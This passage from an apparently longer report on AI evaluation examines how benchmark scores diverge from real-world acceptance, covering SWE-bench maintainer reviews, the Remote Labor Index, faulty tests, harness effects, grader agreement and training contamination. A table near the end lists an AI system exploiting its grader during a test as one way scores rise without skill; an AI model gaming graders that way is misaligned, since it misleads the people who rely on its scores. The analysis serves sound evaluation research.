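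After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If $A$ is the average share of attempts that passed the tests and $M$ the share that the maintainers accepted, both in per cent, then

$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2,$$

which gives an $A$ of about 58 and an $M$ of about 23. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed, or 58% after adjustment. METR's own summary is that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

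These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. But tests can be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one specific change, so another valid repair may fail. METR had the maintainers look at 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and they found a wrongly rejected repair for only one problem. METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, but correcting for an error rate of that size made little difference.

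The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was badly written by the project's standards. The Decoder noted that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in code quality.

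Functional errors and bad style count against the benchmark in different ways. If a patch passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem, its pass mark is wrong, and Kane's scoring inference fails. The pass mark is correct for a badly written patch that works, because the tests weren't designed to check style, but it shouldn't be read as a prediction that a maintainer would accept the patch.

Models may also rank differently when judged on qualities the tests ignore. METR calculated each model's 50% time horizon from the automatic grader's results and again from the maintainers' verdicts. Sonnet 4.5's fell from about 50 minutes to 8, and GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes, the second longest of the five, to 2 minutes, level with the oldest model. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's problems cover a narrow range of lengths, so the new order is only suggestive.

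METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainers had rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. METR describes the results as very similar to the main ones, but the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the original gap came from patches that the maintainers considered nearly ready.

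METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a maintainer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers were also judging old problems without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and may have recognised some of the human patches. One condition favoured the models, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally expect a developer to supply. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), a study of 18 larger tasks, found that poor test coverage was one reason working code often couldn't be used as it stood.

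### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name to measure how much remote work AI agents can automate. The benchmark consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the main score, three human evaluators judge each project, rather than an automatic grader. They compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as meeting the brief at least as well.

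When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports July 2026 results of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models probably account for only part of the rise, because the new runs also had better harnesses and larger budgets, up to $150 a project for Fable 5 compared with $30 at launch. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

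The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge, hoping to avoid the cost of human evaluators. It adjusted the judge until the judge's overall pass rate on four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators, then tried it on two models not used in the adjustment.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
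| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for comparing them. But it would be dangerous to use its scores to certify what a model can do, because it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two or three. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors can arise. The brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which current agents often can't do reliably.

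Results on the index also show that a METR time horizon measured on coding tasks is little help in predicting whether an agent can complete a project of the same length in another trade. Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

Completing a commission is only part of a freelancer's job. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, but a designer, for example, has to find out what the client wants before there is a brief to follow. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over an entire profession.

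### Research judged by the people who had done it

Scoring original research with a program is harder still, since nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing credit to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading conference. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the result.

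Reviewers gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, including searching the literature, running hundreds of experiments on rented processors and repairing the machines when they crashed. Their initial ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned them after weak results, and drew sweeping conclusions from the failures. Most AI research benchmarks give agents a fixed metric to improve, so they test the engineering but not the choices that got these papers rejected.

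Unlike the coding agents in METR's study, these agents had many chances to revise. They repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started over with a different approach. More rounds of review might fix a maintainer's complaints about style, but they did little to fix a badly chosen experiment. Human comments might have helped more, because the AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones and the agents gave both similar weight.

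The experts had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have judged harshly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the papers either, which counts against bias. The team also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw many of the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original harness caused them.

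### When people do the work with an AI system's help

Many AI systems give advice that someone else has to act on. Testing the system alone leaves out how that person affects the result.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the laboratory production of a virus. Four people with AI help (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

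Models of the time did very well on written questions about such work. Götting and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

The 43.8% on the virology test and the 5.2% in the trial aren't comparable, because the test marks a model's answers while the trial measures how much difference a model makes to a novice. Novices without a model did no better. The trial also couldn't measure that difference precisely, because far fewer novices finished than the researchers had planned for (18.8% of the unaided group and 40.4% of the aided group). It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates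 ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have cut success to about a quarter of the unaided rate or more than doubled it.

Partial results look better for the models. The novices with AI help seem to have got further than those without it, although few finished. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the aided group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the unaided group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The aided group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and the exception was completing the DNA task. A later pooled analysis estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

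Some of the trouble came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The users may have contributed too, since two-fifths of the aided group never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells partly depends on looking at them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the tests are partly to blame. Experts write the questions and include the right technical terms and details, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong.

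A University of Oxford trial shows the users' part more clearly, because the models and the people worked on the same cases. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as see a family doctor or call an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than those without a chatbot. For the decision about what to do, the figures were 56.3% for the models alone and less than 44.2% for the people using them.

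The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information, and the chatbot sometimes replied with misleading or wrong information. Neither standard benchmarks nor tests with simulated users had predicted these problems.

The models knew enough to name most of the conditions, since they named them when they had the whole description. But the users aren't necessarily to blame, because a chatbot for the public has to ask about whatever they leave out, as a doctor does. The models' score on complete descriptions would be a better guide to the chatbot's performance if only doctors used it, since they would supply the relevant facts themselves. The insurer's archived claims raise the same difficulty, because a clerk has already asked the customer all the questions.

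### How reliable the job's own standard is

Expert judges also make mistakes, and adjusting for them is less simple than dividing by 68%. As with an AI grader, both kinds of error matter. If maintainers accept a share $s$ of good patches, $f$ of bad ones and $a$ of all patches, the share that is good is

$$g = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

METR's adjustment uses an estimate that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and assumes they accept no bad ones. Since maintainers accepted 39% of the passing patches, about 58% of those patches would be good. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the share falls to about half. METR didn't measure how often they accept bad patches, which would have required including some patches with known faults in the review. The 68% estimate is also rough because it rests on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so even if maintainers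 accept no bad patches, the share of good ones could be anywhere from 50% to 73%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Scientific reviewers are no more consistent. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. The agents' papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6, far enough below the acceptance threshold that this inconsistency probably didn't change the outcome, but it would matter a great deal for a paper near the threshold.

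For the Remote Labor Index, Scale AI reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the work failed, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on about 94% of them. The figure shows that the evaluators agreed most of the work was bad, but it is little evidence that they would pick the same good projects.

Small samples are a further weakness, as they are in examinations where doctors see only a few simulated patients. Two failures in two attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate up to 78%. The written reviews make a rate that high hard to believe, but they are qualitative evidence that readers have to judge for themselves. Even in the much larger Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's 38 successes in 240 projects give an interval from about 12% to 21%. Results can also change while judging is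 unfinished. The Decoder reported an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

Testers keep samples small because testing whole jobs takes a lot of money and time. One run of the Remote Labor Index could cost $36,000 in model time at $150 a project, not counting the evaluators' pay. In the laboratory trial, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or more than 22,000 hours of work for nine completed sequences.

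By the time such results appear, AI developers have usually released better models. The laboratory trial appeared about six months after its last session, and the newest model METR tested was about six months old at publication. Kirgis and colleagues used more recent models but couldn't test Anthropic's strongest, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Ways of working also change. METR (2026) reports that many software developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task takes them.

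Some findings go out of date faster than others. The Remote Labor Index's 2.5% was outdated within months as a measure of what agents could do. A grader that doesn't check readability will have that flaw until someone fixes it, but the size of the resulting error can change as models get better at producing readable code, or work that merely looks finished. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic pass rate, but the difference was much smaller and statistically inconclusive when it looked only at the leading model of each period.

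### Finding the cause of a gap

If a system does well on a test but badly by the standard of the job, the insurer could find out why by changing one thing at a time.

| What the insurer compares | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| A program's marks and a claims manager's marks for the same settlements | The program marks wrongly or ignores something the job requires |
| The manager's marks before and after the system revises its work | How much the system gains from comments and another try |
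| Results from complete files and results from conversations with customers | Whether the system gets the facts it needs and makes itself understood |
| The same model with different instructions or harnesses | How much of the failure comes from the set-up |

Suppose the program passes 85% of settlements, the manager accepts 60%, and after one round of comments she accepts 75%. The program overstated the share of acceptable first drafts by 25 points. The system could produce acceptable work more often than its first drafts suggested, but only with a manager reading and commenting on each one. The remaining 10-point gap might come from the model, its instructions or the manager's inconsistency.

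METR can't say how much of its gap a second attempt would close, because it compared only the program's marks with the maintainers'. The Oxford researchers compared models given complete descriptions with models that relied on what people told them, so their result mainly concerns the conversations between people and models. Hong and colleagues didn't measure how well experts would have done with the models' advice, so they can't say how much of the disappointing result came from the advice and how much from the novices.

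A buyer can sometimes do without an explanation of the gap. If the insurer plans to send out first drafts unread, it needs only the 60% figure. If it plans to have a manager comment on every draft, it can expect 75%, but it must also pay for her time.

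## Audits of faulty tasks, graders and test settings

A benchmark score also depends on whether the test works. The answer key for one of the insurer's archived claims might contain the wrong settlement, or the grader might accept an empty file. Such faults don't average out over a longer test.

Suppose a share $a$ of the items reject every answer, right or wrong, and a share $b$ accept every answer. A system with a true success rate $p$ then has an expected score of

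$$s = b + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If 10% of the items reject every answer and none accept every answer, a system with a true success rate of 85% scores 76.5% and misses the insurer's pass mark of 80%. If 10% accept every answer and none reject every answer, a system with a true success rate of 78% scores 80.2% and passes. Equal numbers of both faults cancel out only for a system that is right half the time. With 10% of each, the system with the 85% true rate scores 78% and still fails.

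### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 coding problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. (The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave this percentage as a share of the whole benchmark, but it applies only to the audited problems.)

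In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced a detail that the description didn't require. For one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests look for a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses another one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One problem from the mathematics package SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original developer fixed at the same time.

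If the 82 faulty problems always rejected correct work, a flawless programmer could pass only the other 418 and would score 83.6%. At a pass mark of 85%, even that programmer would fail. Yet *SWE-bench*, an online summary of results, lists a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the faulty problems can't always reject. If $r$ is the share of them that a solver passes, the highest possible score is

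$$1 - 0.164\,(1-r).$$

To reach 93.9%, a model must pass at least 63% of the faulty problems, even if it passes all the others.

A solver can pass a faulty problem by guessing the missing detail, knowing the project's conventions or remembering the published fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an option named "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly call for. The model's written reasoning included information about the option from Django's release notes. A flawless programmer who had never seen these projects could therefore score below a weaker one who had.

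OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company built the benchmark partly to track how well its models could act on their own, one of the risks it monitored. A test that rejects correct work is unsafe for that purpose because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

Estimates of the share of faulty problems vary with how auditors look for them. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 faulty. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% are faulty. Both audits started from problems that models often failed, so they were better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Maintainers who reviewed passing patches for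 METR found many that METR could not count as mergeable.

### A replacement with similar faults

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

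An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each suspicious task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

If every broken task rejected correct work, a flawless solver would score about 70%, ten points below the actual record. But some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. This is the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Leaving these tasks out of the calculation raises the flawless solver's score to 75% or 77%, depending on the review. The best model still scored higher, so it must have passed some tasks that the reviewers expected to reject correct work.

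*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited the whole benchmark and concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or had tests that were too narrow. Excluding the lenient tests brings the figures from OpenAI's two reviews down to 23% and 25%, closer to the post's estimate.

These faults create much more uncertainty than sampling does. With 731 tasks, a 95% confidence interval around 80.3% runs from about 77% to 83%. But if 30% of the tasks are broken and nobody knows how many of them the model passed, its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. That range includes rates well below 80%, so the score alone can't show whether the model meets an 80% pass mark.

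### An agent that passes by doing nothing

Some tests give credit for work that a system never did. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in conversations with a simulated customer. At the end, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent refuses them and leaves the database unchanged.

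Some τ-bench tasks count as passed if the database is left unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

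Another agent that scores 60% on the airline tasks and passes all the impossible ones has completed only 22 of every 62 possible requests, or 35%. Some of its refusals may have been skilful, but nobody can tell which from the database. The insurer would have the same problem with claims it ought to reject. A system that crashes pays nobody, so it would pass the test on all of those claims unless the grader also checked that the customer received a refusal with the right reason. Running a do-nothing agent before any real one is an easy way to find this kind of fault.

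Zhu and colleagues audited ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass some tasks without the intended skill or fail them despite having it. Seven of the ten had graders that didn't reliably detect success. These flaws could make scores too high or too low.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect found |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests change the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout in memory | The share of correct programs was 31 points too high |
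| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The grader looks for a delay command in a log without checking that the command ran | Scores were 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld (computer tasks), Chrome section | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score was 28 points too low |

A buyer can't correct for faults like these by lowering every benchmark score by a standard amount. The OSWorld result also shows that a test can pass an audit at release and break later without anyone editing it.

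### The harness and other settings

Even with sound tasks and a sound grader, the same model can score differently in different harnesses. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Brand and Denain saw models fail problems because they couldn't operate the tools their harness supplied. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when the organisation upgraded its own harness in February 2026.

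Other choices matter less. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that omitting them would change GPT-5 mini's official leaderboard score by 0.1 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, one model scored from 74% to 80% with different prompts and randomness settings, but the differences were within sampling error.

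An open model's benchmark score can depend heavily on which company hosts it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI's results for the model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond ranged from around 80% with some hosts to below 40% with others. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests, and Epoch AI counted those as failures in this experiment. If the insurer certified the model with one host and then moved to a cheaper one, it would need to test again.

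ARC-AGI-3 produced an even larger gap. The benchmark requires an agent to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games and scores it on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The lower score came from the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

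Each figure is the best of six results at different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the two harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort (17.5% against 98.0%). With a pass mark of 80%, the model would have failed at every effort level in the standard harness and passed at every level in the other.

OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness held its models back. It reported that preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends testing with both features on because its products use them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that common conditions make comparisons between companies fair.

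ARC Prize's argument is about ranking models. To certify a product, a tester should use the harness that customers will get, so OpenAI has the better argument for its own products. A firm that runs the model in its own simpler software can't rely on the 99.9% score.

Mixing the two kinds of score also distorts comparisons between models. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this mistake and says the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

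### Agreement between graders

When people or AI models do the grading, a tester can check whether two graders give the same verdicts. Because chance alone can produce high agreement, as in the Remote Labor Index example, testers often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance. Suppose two of the insurer's graders each pass 85% of settlements and agree on 80% of them. By chance they would agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or 74.5%. Kappa is therefore only 0.22, and near the pass mark the result could easily depend on which of them did the grading.

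*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Caban picked the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for grading that decides whether to deploy a system, and 0.67 for exploratory research. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two graders and missing marks.

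Agreement also depends on what the graders have to judge. When Caban and three AI models independently classified the 55 papers, they agreed closely on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected measure (an alpha of 0.83). When they judged whether the measure suited the study, the share of papers each one faulted ranged from 61% to 84%.

High agreement doesn't make the verdicts right. The pylint tests could reject the same correct repair every time, with perfect consistency.

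### How many benchmark developers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review led by the University of Oxford in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. The developers of 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most (78.2%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested.

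At least 27% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied partly on tasks chosen because they were easy to obtain, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One example of a convenient source is AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger ones.

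The percentages are approximate. Two experts separately reviewed 46 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52. A benchmark without published evidence may still be sound, but a buyer who relies on it has to supply the evidence.

### Why rankings survive better than pass marks

Defenders of benchmarks can accept all these faults and still argue that the rankings are useful. The formula at the start of this section supports them if the faulty items affect every system in the same way, because a system with a higher true rate then still has a higher expected score, however far both scores are from the true rates.

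The image-recognition experiment by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, is good evidence for this defence. They found that a model's accuracy on their new ImageNet images followed almost a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

The most likely explanation for the drop in scores on the new test images is that they were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of the new images they had collected, the models nearly regained their original scores. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their models to the old images for years, newer models should have lost more, since they came after more rounds of tuning, but they lost slightly less. Sampling error was also too small to explain the drop, because the new set had 10,000 images.

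At a pass mark of 75%, at least 30 of the models would have passed on the old images and none on the new ones. The widely used ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0% but ranked 21st on both sets.

A tester who knew the formula could convert the mark of 75% to about 63% for the new images. But finding the formula requires running many models on both sets, and neither set is the correct one.

The rankings of AI agents may be less robust, because faulty tasks often affect agents differently. An agent that does nothing gains from impossible requests, and a model that remembers a project's release notes gains from tests that demand unstated details. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research on weak tests in SWE-bench Verified, which found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

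Ofir Press, who helped create SWE-bench, pointed out in a Hacker News discussion that systems scoring below 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified still have room to improve. However, a higher score isn't always an improvement. Two systems that solve the same 418 sound problems can differ by up to 16 points, depending on how many of the 82 faulty ones they pass. Once an auditor has identified the faulty problems, a tester can leave them out and rescore both systems on the rest.

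## Scores raised without the skill

Test faults distort scores even when nobody exploits them. Scores can also rise because a developer, or the AI system itself, has found a way to earn credit without the skill being tested. Researchers have documented four ways this happens.

| How the score rises | Who acts | What a high score then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers enter the training data | The developer, often by accident | The system remembers some of the answers |
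| Training prepares the system for this type of test | The developer, usually within the rules | The system handles this format well, and perhaps the job too |
| The developer tries many versions and submits the best | The developer, within whatever limits the tester sets | One version did well, partly by luck |
| The system exploits the grader | The system, during the test | The grader has a weakness |

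### Answers in the training data

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, where many benchmarks are also available, so a model may have seen test questions and answers before the test. This problem is known as contamination. Memorised answers raise a score in the same way as faulty tasks that accept any answer. A system that settles 75% of unfamiliar claims correctly would reach the insurer's pass mark of 80% if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Unlike faulty tasks, memorised answers help only the systems that saw them, so contamination can change how systems rank as well as whether they pass.

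Faulty tests were only part of the reason OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, quotes OpenAI's finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the problem and the answer. The models had therefore seen some of the tasks, but we can't tell how many points they gained from having seen them, because a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out.

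Developers try to keep test items out of training data by searching for matching text. But this search can miss paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark, according to research reviewed in *BAITBENCH* (2026). *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The check left out the benchmarks' reference answers, so it could miss a training task that gave away a solution without resembling the question. It also covered only the new training tasks, and a model's earlier training data may have included the same benchmarks.

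### Training aimed at the type of test

A developer can also train a model on tasks like those in a test without using the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, treat this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

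They tested 56 language models that had not yet had any training for conversation, using MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They described accuracy $A$ by the equation

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of training computation, $\alpha$ is how fast accuracy grows with it, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead for the same amount of computation. That lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

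The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice before testing it again. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant. As a check, the researchers trained copies of older models on the same kinds of task. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but that lead also disappeared when both groups were given equal practice.

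Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the lead depended on the format of the questions. In two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the tester normally checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer and older models did about equally well in that format, but a large gap appeared when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice.

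| Benchmark | Gap without listed options | Gap with multiple choice | Gap with multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |

The newer models' higher MMLU scores therefore came mostly from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more.

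The study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also adds to the dispute over abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. The jump on MMLU remained when they used a continuous score, which counts against the view that all-or-nothing scoring explains every jump. Practice on 64,000 examples made the jump come earlier, with models starting to beat guessing at less than one-twentieth of the computation they had needed before.

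How well the correction works depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset they used for practice. They propose a method that needs only one solved example. After that, the model practises on the test's own questions without seeing the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the one it gives most often. To check that this didn't just fit the model to the test, they had models practise on half the questions and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

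Wang and Heckel applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other teams had trained further for reasoning. The reported lead of those versions over the original averaged 27 points, and most of it disappeared once all the models had equal practice. But a version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead.

Equal practice makes a ranking fairer, but which score a buyer should compare with a pass mark depends on how it will use the model. The score after practice is the better guide if the insurer plans to train the model further on its own claims, and the score before practice is better if it will use the product as sold. Practice also produces a real gain when the job has the same form as the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that selects training documents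 by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10% of the text. An insurer would benefit from a model trained that way on documents like its claims, but not from one that has only become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

### Choosing which result to submit

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the one they prefer. A model that leads another by 100 points on the leaderboard's scale wins about 64% of the contests between them.

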